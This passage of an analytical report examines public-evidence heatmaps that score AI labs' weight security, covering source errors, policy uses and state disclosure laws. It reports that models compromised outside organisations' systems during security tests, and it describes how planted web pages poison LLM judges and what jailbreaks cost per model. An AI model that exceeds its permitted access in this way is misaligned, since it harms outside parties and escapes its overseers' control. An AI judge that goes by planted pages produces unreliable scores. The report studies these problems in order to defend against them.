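| Range of company scores | 17–83% | 13–83% |
| Apple | "Not fully assessed" | Scored on all 30 indicators, 13% |
| Anthropic on weight security | 75% | 67% |
| Average for marking AI-generated content | 48% | 92% |
| Companies with zero for marking AI-generated content | 6 | 1 |

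The 75 percent score is impossible, because three yes-or-no indicators can only produce 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. A simple program could catch this kind of error, but it wouldn't detect that Apple's score was missing.

By April 2026, Longterm Wiki had corrected the authors but kept all the other errors in the table. A partial correction may make the page more misleading, because a reader who checks the authors first will be reassured. The April copy also listed the website of My Green Lab, a nonprofit that promotes sustainable scientific laboratories, as the "official website" for its topic. A pipeline searching for one percentage might miss this error, which a person would notice at once.

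The wiki also displays quality scores out of 100 for its pages. Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki* says that only an automated grading pipeline may set these scores, "never manually". A model judge could easily mistake them for a sign that a person had checked the facts.

The original study also contains errors. Its text gives Adobe 36.7 percent, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50. The average for all companies is 54 percent in the conference version's abstract, 53.3 in its results section, and 52 on the publisher's web page for the study. None of these differences is large, but a scorer who records only "the White House study" as the source can't explain where a figure came from.

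A pipeline should use a summary only to find the original, then quote the original. If a wiki, a blog and a news story all repeat the same company page, they count as one source. Some summaries don't identify an original that can be traced. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI removed a provision from its safety framework in April 2025 without listing the change, but the footnote cites only an unnamed "changelog analysis" with no link. Anyone with copies of the framework from before and after that date could check the claim by comparing them.

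### Planted pages

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how easily a false page can get into a chatbot's answer when little else exists on the topic, a gap researchers call a data void. They invented 56 harmless false claims and published one web page for each. One page described a made-up safety study to explain why small aircraft at an air show were red. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, for 504 answers in total. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer repeated the planted content, cited the page or listed it as a source.

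| How visible the website was | Planted pages | Answers | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 180 | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 189 | 29% |
| Low | 15 | 135 | 0% |
| All | 56 | 504 | 31% |

Neither the choice of model nor the tone of the question changed the success rate much. Of the 149 answers that repeated or cited planted content, only 27 percent included a warning or expressed any doubt. That share was 41 percent for sceptical questions and 16 percent for neutral ones. Telling a judge to be sceptical may therefore help, but it would still accept most planted pages without comment.

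Many cells without evidence in a security heatmap are data voids, because almost nobody has written about whether a particular lab has a particular control. A fake audit report could raise the lab's score in such a cell, and a fake post by a "former engineer" could change the cell from grey (no evidence) to 0.

The success rates probably won't be exactly the same for a judge scoring AI labs. Guerra and colleagues mostly asked about things that don't exist, whereas a search about a famous lab returns plenty of real pages. The models they tested are no longer the newest, and a judge can retrieve a page without accepting its claims. But they used only one page per claim, and a determined attacker could publish several that seem to confirm each other. Their pages also looked ordinary and contained no hidden instructions to the model, so a filter for such instructions wouldn't have caught them.

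A fixed list of accepted publishers would keep out most planted pages. A page from anywhere else could prompt a person to look further, but it shouldn't change a score until an independent source confirms it. In a data void there will often be no such source, so the cell should stay grey. But a genuine whistleblower might also publish on an unknown website. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to judge whether a page is planted or expresses a niche or new view, so the pipeline should send these pages to a reviewer instead of deleting them.

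### Writing for the scorer

Labs have more reason than anyone else to influence their scores, and they can do it without lying because some points take little effort to earn. In the White House study, all 16 companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium, though the researchers weren't sure that it actually shared information about risks. Meta's partnerships with two child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave such points even when a company's other behaviour suggested the opposite.

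These companies probably weren't trying to earn the points, since the study came out after they had acted. But once a rubric is public, a lab can see which sentences would raise its score, and those sentences may not need much substance. The labels that Lee and Kim used counted even vague vision statements as "governance", so a sustainability rating built on them would reward companies for writing about their aspirations.

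A page's writing style might also affect whether a search finds it. In a side study of difficult search questions, Guerra and colleagues found that pages with accurate technical terms had 2.3 times the odds of being retrieved by ChatGPT, and that pages with plain-language explanations had lower odds of being cited. These are only correlations, and in the main experiment, pages with technical terms, statistics and similar features did no better than pages without them. If the effect is real, a lab with a technical security page would have an advantage over one that explained the same controls simply.

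Good wording is hard to interpret. Lab D, the fictional lab from the worked example, scored 2 because its model report exempted research copies from the two-person rule. Suppose that after the heatmap comes out, Lab D publishes a new sentence: "In every environment, our systems reject a request to read or copy full weights until two people approve it." This sentence fits the rubric and would score 3. The lab may have extended the rule to research copies because of the heatmap, which would be an excellent result. Or its communications department may have written the sentence to match the rubric, with no change in practice. The heatmap's makers know to ask when the rule began to cover research copies only because they kept the old report.

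Keeping the rubric secret would prevent this, but it would also stop labs from properly disputing their scores, which seems worse. A better approach would be to ask for facts that are hard to supply without having the control, such as the date it took effect, the systems it covers and the number of requests it has blocked. The rubric's makers can also test whether the judge rewards wording by giving it pairs of fictional passages that describe the same control, one in the rubric's language and one in ordinary words, and checking whether the first scores higher.

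Giving labs a right of reply helps with all these problems, but mostly when the error lowers a lab's score. A lab has little reason to point out an outdated page or a copied error that raises its score. The makers should therefore publish the draft records, with their quotations and sources, and invite objections from outside researchers, employees and rival labs as well.

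## Do public-evidence scores track real security?

When Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a reader said that Google seemed to have better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting its assets. Stein-Perlman shared the impression but couldn't include it in the scores, because the quality of a lab's security was hard to capture "with objective criteria based on public information". One reply pointed out that Google uses physical security keys for logins, which other companies don't reliably do, but its writer wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like.

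Google scored worse than OpenAI and Anthropic on weight security in the White House study but narrowly better in AI Lab Watch's security row. If Stein-Perlman's impression is right, the White House study ranked Google wrongly, and AI Lab Watch ranked it correctly but by a margin too small to mean much. The impression may be wrong, because it came from outsiders and Google's experience with other products doesn't show how Google DeepMind stores its weights. Finding out which score is better would require a measure of security that doesn't depend on what the labs publish.

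### Estimates of the labs' levels

Most estimates put the leading labs between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. The *Financial Times* story mentioned earlier put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after a series of security lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026, puts frontier labs broadly at SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most labs at SL2 to SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

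| Lab | Weight-security points in the White House study, end of 2024 | AI Lab Watch's security row, July 2025 | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 of 3 | 3% | At or just below SL3 (news report, 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2 of 3 | 0% | Slightly above SL2 (AI Lab Watch, 2025); at or just below SL3 (news report, 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 1 of 3 | 5% | At least SL2 (AI Lab Watch, 2025) |
| xAI | Not scored | 0% | Below SL3 (AI Lab Watch, 2025) |

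The scores and estimates are roughly compatible, but the estimates are too coarse to test the scores. Anthropic and OpenAI tie in both the White House study and the news report. The table has only a minimum for Google DeepMind, so it can't show whether Google is ahead of the other two.

Some of the estimates also rely on the same documents as the scores. AI Lab Watch produced both a score and several of the estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap* draws on Anthropic's own risk report when it credits the company with two measures that go some way beyond SL3. One measure lets machines run only approved programs. The other limits how fast data can leave the network, though SL4 requires hardware to enforce that limit. According to the essay, OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less detail. A specialist who works from public documents can therefore favour labs that publish more,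 just as a model judge can. Of these estimates, only the news report clearly uses inside information.

Even perfect estimates of real security would provide only a weak test of the scores, because there are so few labs. Four labs can be ranked in 24 ways, so a meaningless score would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the true order. With ten labs, the rank correlation between scores and real security (1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship) would have to reach about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

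### The Mythos Preview access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It offered the model to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group got access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. About two weeks later, the group still had access and had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

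Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had accessed Anthropic's Mythos model, citing documentation and a person familiar with the matter (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor's environment.

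These accounts contain no report that anyone copied the weights. Closing an account cuts off someone who can only send requests to the model, but it doesn't stop a thief who has the weights from running it. A heatmap about weight security could therefore correctly leave every cell unchanged after this incident. But many readers would expect a "security" heatmap to reflect it, so the title should make clear what the heatmap covers.

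David Lindner, a security chief at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. That seems plausible, but his inference that China must already have got in is a guess.

Anthropic had other lapses that spring. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March a misconfigured publishing system revealed Mythos Preview early, and that later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The only incident the essay lists for OpenAI is from 2023, when a hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

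### Why a few incidents can't rank labs

On a simple count of these incidents, Anthropic would rank below OpenAI, although it did better than or as well as OpenAI on both security scores in the table above. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because the number of known breaches depends on much more than security:

known breaches = serious attempts × share that succeed × share detected × share made public

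The figures below are for two fictional labs.

| | Lab E | Lab F |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 200 | 100 |
| Successful attempts | 4 (2%) | 10 (10%) |
| Breaches that someone detects | 3 (75%) | 2 (20%) |
| Breaches that become public | 3 (all) | 1 (half) |

An attempt on Lab F is five times as likely to succeed, yet Lab E has three times as many known breaches.

Attack rates probably differ between real labs. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, which may have made it a more attractive target.

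Detection varies too, as a series of accidents in July 2026 showed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which it did only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lab that never did such a review would have a cleaner public record.

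Disclosure is just as uneven. Anthropic published the July incidents itself, whereas the Mythos Preview access became public because somebody talked to Bloomberg.

Even if attack, detection and disclosure rates were equal, chance would affect how many known breaches each lab had. If two equally secure labs had three known breaches between them, there would be a 25 percent chance that all three were at the same lab. There are also almost no known thefts of model weights, the event that matters most.

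Incidents are more useful for choosing the rows of a grid. The Mythos Preview access came through a contractor, and the July accidents involved a testing partner. A grid that covers only a lab's own staff and machines would miss both problems, so the rows should also cover which outside companies can reach the lab's models and what the lab checks about them. An incident can also lower the score in a single cell when it contradicts a specific claim, for example if a lab has written that only named employees can use an unreleased model and someone else has used it.

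### Reading documents and attacking systems

Direct tests avoid some of these problems because the testers make the same attempts on everyone and count every success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, for each of four models. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for less than about $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

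Despite its name, the leaderboard measures how well models resist misuse. It doesn't measure how well labs protect their weights, so Google's poor result doesn't contradict the impression that Google has the best information security of the three.

The leaderboard allows a small test of document-based scores, though only for misuse. A year earlier, Stein-Perlman had used public information to score companies on preventing misuse. Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI with 9 percent, Google DeepMind with 4 and xAI with 1. FAR.AI's costs fit that order, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied at the top. A random ranking of the four companies would fit those costs one time in twelve, so this is mildly encouraging. Companies that work harder on safeguards may also write more about them, which would make their documents a useful sign of what they do. This may be less true of weight security, where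 labs have better reasons to keep their defences private.

The nearest public example of a direct test of a lab's own systems comes from October 2026. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to get into business software used by Anthropic. Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* also reports that the flaws were in other companies' software.

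Anthropic gave a milder account. It said Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, after spending days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and giving up. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Both companies have a reason to present the test favorably, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has customers to reassure. If both accounts are accurate, the test showed a weakness in the software Anthropic buys and some strength in the software it writes. Neither company mentioned model weights in its account.

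Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, so Anthropic's result can't be used to rank the labs. Comparing the labs' security would also be harder than comparing how well their models resist jailbreaks. Anyone who can use a model can try to jailbreak it, but testers can't legally try to steal a lab's weights without its permission.

### What older standards suggest

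Other industries have used security standards for much longer. In *Optimizing Proactive Measures for Security Operations*, Stevens (2020) audited four sets of US requirements, covering tax data, payment cards, the electricity grid and government cloud services, for security problems that could remain even if an organisation complied. In the cloud standard, Stevens found ambiguous specifications, outdated references and threats that the standard didn't account for, including states with privileged access. Stevens also surveyed security professionals and concluded that compliance alone is not enough. Some organisations had to repair problems that compliance programmes had caused.

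This research shows that an organisation can comply and still be vulnerable, but it doesn't test whether compliant organisations suffer fewer breaches. Stevens wrote that "little to no research" showed how well planning, baseline standards and similar measures worked in practice.

One of Stevens's own case studies, at New York City's cyber defence agency, shows what better evidence could look like, because it measured what happened after new defences were installed. Staff learned a method for analysing threats, then designed and installed the defences. Over 120 days, these prevented five hijackings of privileged accounts and dealt with 541 intrusion attempts, which an outsider could not have counted from the agency's public documents. The work also led to fixes for three previously unknown flaws in web servers. A study of one organisation can't show that the method works everywhere.

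Scores in a public heatmap may not reflect the controls labs really have, and those controls may not stop attackers. These two uncertainties compound. Suppose, for illustration, that scores correlate at 0.6 with labs' real controls, and that those controls correlate at 0.5 with resistance to theft. If scores are related to resistance only through the controls, they correlate with it at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which means they account for only about 9 percent of the variation in resistance between labs.

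Some firms also rate companies' security from outside without relying on what the companies write, for instance by scanning their internet-facing systems for outdated software. A rating like this could work well across thousands of ordinary companies and still be impossible to check on AI labs. Take 10,000 companies, 200 of which will have a breach within a year, and an imaginary rating that flags 90 percent of those 200 and 10 percent of the others:

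| | Companies | Breached within a year | Share breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,160 | 180 | 16% |
| Not flagged | 8,840 | 20 | 0.2% |

An insurer would find this rating very useful, even though most flagged companies have no breach. But ten labs with the same breach rate would have one breach between them every five years on average, so it would take decades to learn whether the rating works for labs. A rating that predicts theft of customer records also might not predict theft of model weights, which labs may keep on systems that outside scans can't reach.

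### What nobody has tested

Nobody appears to have tested whether labs with higher scores for weight security are harder to steal weights from. A fair test would finalize the scores first, then give the same team the same number of days at each lab to reach a decoy file as large as a real set of weights. The team should repeat the test with different levels of access, such as those of an outsider, a contractor and an employee, because a lab could do well against one and badly against another.

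It is also unknown how often a coloured cell is right about the lab. That would be easier to measure, because a grid has far more cells than labs. If someone with inside access checked 40 randomly chosen cells where labs say they have a control, and found the control in 36, the estimated accuracy of such cells would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 77 to 96 percent. Accuracy might differ a lot between labs, so a high average wouldn't justify trusting every lab's statements equally.

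When a lab's score rises from one yearly heatmap to the next, its security may not have improved. If scores rise much faster than labs could plausibly have done the security work, the heatmaps' makers should suspect that they are measuring better writing in the labs' public documents.

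## What can policymakers use such a heatmap for?

Policymakers can use the heatmap to decide what to ask a lab, since a wrong cell would at worst prompt an unnecessary question that the lab can clear up in one email. Using it to issue certificates or fines is riskier because mistakes do more harm and are harder to undo, and nobody has shown that scores based on public evidence track how hard a lab's weights are to steal.

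| Decision | Is a heatmap good enough? |
|---|---|
| Finding controls that no lab writes about | Yes, after a thorough search |
| Drafting questions for a lab | Yes |
| Checking a legal duty to publish | Mostly, but a person has to read the document |
| Tracking changes in disclosure | Yes, if the rubric and the judge stay the same |
| Choosing whom to inspect | As one input among several |
| Buying access to a model | Only for writing the questions and contract terms |
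| Certifying a lab | No |
| Imposing a penalty | No, though it can lead to evidence |

### Gaps and questions

If a control's row is grey for every lab, the indicator may use words that no lab uses. Whatever the reason, an official can ask every lab the same question in confidence. Because this singles out no lab, an error in the heatmap does little damage.

A grey row is alarming mainly for controls that labs normally mention. For other controls, it doesn't prove that the whole industry lacks the control. In the earlier example, 60 percent of labs have a control, 20 percent of those say so, and 2 percent of the others falsely claim it, so each lab has an 87 percent chance of being silent. If labs decide independently, all ten would be silent about 25 percent of the time, and in that case five or six of them would typically have the control. If 90 percent of labs with the control disclosed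 it, the chance of all ten being silent would be less than 1 in 2,000.

Policymakers can turn gaps in a single lab's public documents into questions for that lab. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, to see what each report left out. The paper was about misuse, but its method would also work for security.

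Lab D, the fictional lab from the worked example, wrote that research copies of its weights "follow a separate process". An official could ask who approves research copies, whether the system blocks unapproved ones, and how many exist. These questions are much harder to answer with a slogan than "Are your weights secure?" The lab can also reply in private.

### What the laws make labs publish

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's new law take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties below apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence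 Safety Measures Act* and, for New York, a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| Duty of a large developer | States | What public text can show |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | All three | Whether the passage exists and how detailed it is |
| Publish and justify a material change to the framework within 30 days | All three | Whether a justification appeared in time, if someone kept the old version |
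| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | All three | Whether the summaries exist, but not whether they are accurate |
| Follow its own framework | All three | Only contradictions that reach the public |
| Make no materially false statement about following it | All three | Only contradictions that reach the public |
| Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours elsewhere | All three | Almost nothing |
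| Send the state regular summaries of risks from its internal use of models | All three | Nothing, because they are confidential |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Illinois | Whether the report appeared and what the auditor concluded |

A lab can have a security control without publishing evidence of it, but if the law requires the lab to "clearly and conspicuously" publish a document and a careful search doesn't find it, the missing document may itself be the violation. A person still has to confirm that the law covers the lab and that the search didn't miss the document. New York will make the first check easier by publishing a list of the large developers that have registered.

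How much a lab has to write is less clear. SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches weight security. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer handles it. A vague sentence might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. A model judge can collect every lab's passage and sort them by detail, but regulators and courts will have to decide how much detail is enough.

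If a heatmap showed that no lab describes how it limits insiders' access, New York's regulator might write a rule about it, whereas California would probably need a new law. DWT notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the RAISE Act, while California's law doesn't give its agency such broad power. The state laws may not last, however, because, according to DWT, a presidential executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and New York's and California's are likely targets.

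In the EU, the AI Office sees more of the Code signatories' risk documentation than the public does, so it has better evidence than any public heatmap provides. For everyone else, a heatmap of the published summaries would mostly show how much each company chose to release.

Policymakers could also use a yearly heatmap to test whether the disclosure laws work. The legislators who passed SB 53 found that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient. METR's collection of framework texts dates from just before the law took effect, so it can serve as a baseline. The same judge could score those passages and today's with the same rubric. More detail in the newer text would suggest that the law had improved disclosure, though labs might have written more anyway. It wouldn't show that their security had improved.

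### Choosing whom to inspect

Regulators can't look closely at every lab. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Two months later, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Large developers will pay the oversight office's costs, so it can grow, but for now it has to choose which labs to examine closely.

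A heatmap can help policymakers choose which labs to inspect, even when a lab's silence about a control is only weak evidence that the control is missing. In the example with a 20 percent disclosure rate, 45 percent of the silent labs lacked the control, compared with 6 percent of the labs that claimed it. An inspector would therefore find the control missing about seven times as often at silent labs.

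This advantage would probably shrink once labs understood the rule. A careless lab could avoid a visit by publishing a confident sentence, so the regulator should pick some labs at random, including ones with reassuring rows. Those visits would also show how often labs' statements are true. The regulator should also consider the possible damage, so a lab with a few grey cells and an extremely capable model may deserve a visit before a lab with many grey cells and a model few thieves would want.

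In California, the heatmap would mostly help officials decide which labs to question. SB 53 gives the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports to review but no right to inspect a lab. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on those incidents, but its figures will be anonymized and combined, so they can't be used to score individual labs.

### What verification would add

SB 53 follows an approach known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that strict rules may soon be wrong because AI changes so fast, but waiting to regulate leaves society exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The evidence can then inform later laws.

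So far the law does much more to support disclosure than checking. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, which readers may want to consider when weighing the advice.

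Brundage and colleagues point out that public information usually omits details such as the exact conditions of a test and whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want auditors to see confidential material, including governance records and the inside of models, and to interview staff. The most sensitive documents could stay on the lab's premises, where a few auditors would read them under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An auditor checking the two-person rule could then look at the access logs and ask an engineer what happens when someone needs approval at night and the second approver is asleep. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but this doesn't undermine their point about missing information.

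Illinois will be the first of the three states to require such audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move "from transparency to verification", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the California and New York laws have no equivalent. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. The lab pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

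These reports could move some cells from "statement" to "outside verification", but fewer than one might expect, because the auditor checks whether the lab has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. A lab with a weak framework can therefore pass. If the framework promises only "appropriate" access controls, a clean report doesn't show whether the lab requires two-person approval. The law's audit section also doesn't stop a lab from replacing a critical auditor, which Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent.

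Redactions will also hide part of the result. The Illinois General Assembly gave state officials a right to the report only "with redactions", although another clause keeps any unredacted copies they hold out of public records. Anyone who grades these reports will need to check that the visible text names the control.

The Illinois law also requires labs to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That will make the summaries easier to collect automatically, but they mainly cover catastrophic risk assessments, so most evidence on weight security will probably stay in ordinary prose.

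### Buying, certifying and fining

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined how seven US compliance regimes enforce security in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes relied on four elements: an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and security gaps were more common. A heatmap provides only a small part of the third element, verification.

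An agency that wants to buy access to a model may need a different heatmap. It needs to know whether the lab will protect the agency's data and keep the service running, while a heatmap on weight security covers how well the lab protects the model's weights from theft. The agency can use the heatmap to draft contract terms, and as a customer it can demand evidence that isn't public. Mitch and colleagues outline a scheme in which the US government would buy only from authorised developers. Each developer would undergo an outside assessment and then vulnerability scans, and the government could withdraw its authorisation. Only labs that wanted government business would take part, so the requirements couldn't be too demanding. Brundage and colleagues would also make audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest terms for areas such as health and defence.

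Third parties rely on a certificate instead of checking for themselves, so certifying a lab requires much better evidence than asking a question does. In the industry-led certification scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe, a developer registers and assesses itself, an outside auditor examines it, and a committee reviews the result before the developer enters a public register. Monitoring continues afterwards. Public documents could help with the self-assessment, but certifying a lab on those alone would amount to accepting its own account of its security.

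Policymakers can use a heatmap to decide which labs to ask for an explanation, but not to impose fines, which require proof of a specific violation. In California and Illinois, the attorney general has to bring a civil case to get a penalty. Suppose a heatmap covers ten labs and ten legal duties, and five of the 100 cells are real violations. A language model that catches all five and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag about ten cells, and about half of those flags will be false. The stored record behind a cell could support a case, for example if it contains two dated documents that contradict each other.

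Even with the right documents, the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks may leave it unclear whether a lab complies. Employees may be able to clarify, and their reports could help all three states enforce their laws. The California and Illinois laws protect staff with safety duties who report violations to the attorney general.

Under Mitch and colleagues' strictest scheme, inspectors would visit developers in person, government testers would try to break in, and a regulator could suspend a developer's operations. They expect this scheme to achieve the most security but also to burden companies the most, including with costs that could slow innovation. Whether the added security is worth the burden depends mostly on how dangerous policymakers think a stolen model would be, and a heatmap doesn't measure that danger.

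### Should anyone publish a ranking?

SB 53's legislators expected transparency to "advance accountability, competition, and public trust", and a ranking might speed this up. Customers and journalists will look at a list of ten labs but not at a heatmap of 430 cells. A low rank could also hurt a lab more than a fine. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any lab large enough to owe it, and New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million only for repeat violations. Two of the three schemes that Mitch and colleagues outline sanction noncompliance by disclosing it publicly, but only after the regulator or certifier has verified it.

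There is little evidence that outside criticism changes labs' behaviour. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings about leading AI models from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk (86 percent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response by the company. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings that the researchers could track, but only one case led to binding action.

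Those figures probably understate the companies' reactions, because a company counted only if it publicly documented a fix and explicitly credited the finding. Like a heatmap, the study can't distinguish a lab that did nothing from one that made a fix without saying why. It also concerns evaluations of models, and a ranking that puts a lab below its rivals might embarrass it more. Still, the 14 percent figure is a reason to doubt that publishing a heatmap would push the worst labs to act.

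A ranking can also give labs bad incentives. Brundage and colleagues worry that even audits with inside access could become a "checkbox exercise", and a scorer who sees only text is even easier to satisfy. Labs may also become less candid. If a lab with a grey cell admits that one engineer can copy the weights alone, the cell becomes a 0, the worst score in the rubric, and the lab looks worse than if it had said nothing. The legal risk of making specific promises gives labs another reason to disclose less.

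The heatmap's makers could rank labs by the lowest score each could have, counting every cell with no public evidence as zero. Admitting that a control is missing then wouldn't lower a lab's score, and disclosing a working control would raise it. This would be a ranking of disclosure and should be titled as one. Labs could still gain from false claims and polished writing.

A heatmap can also help attackers. All its evidence is already public, but the grid saves them the work of collecting it and shows which lab has admitted to a weakness. It would mainly help less capable groups, since a state intelligence agency can run its own search. The most sensitive cells are the zeros. Before publishing a zero, the heatmap's makers could tell the lab privately and give it time to fix the problem, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

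It seems best to publish the heatmap's cells with their evidence but without an overall ranking. Labs would still have a reason to fill their gaps, and a journalist could still ask why one lab describes a control that another never mentions.

### What an official should find on the heatmap

An official who receives a heatmap as one slide in a presentation can't judge it from the colours, so its makers should attach a short label that stays with every copy. The entries below are fictional.

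| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suitable uses | Finding gaps and drafting questions. Not for certification or penalties |
| Standard | SL5 standard, version 0.1 |
| Cut-off date | 1 December 2026 |
| Evidence in the 430 cells | Outside verification 12, statement 61, promise 48, silent 284, not applicable 25 |
| Treatment of silence | No score and no overall ranking |
| Legal duties | The states in which each lab must publish a framework |
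| Search test | Found 31 of 40 disclosures that people had found by hand |
| Scoring test | Judges matched human scorers on 84 of 100 sampled cells. Too high on 11, too low on 5 |
| Judges | Three models, with their versions and makers. Lab names hidden during scoring |
| Replies | Seven of ten labs replied. Four objections remain open and appear in the cells |
| Funding | All funders, and any ties between the makers and the labs |
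| Direct tests of security | None |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or earlier for a lab that changes its framework or reports a breach |

The expiry date adapts an idea from Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. They note that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Documents change more slowly than systems, but a lab can replace its whole framework overnight, and people may keep sharing the old slide for years.
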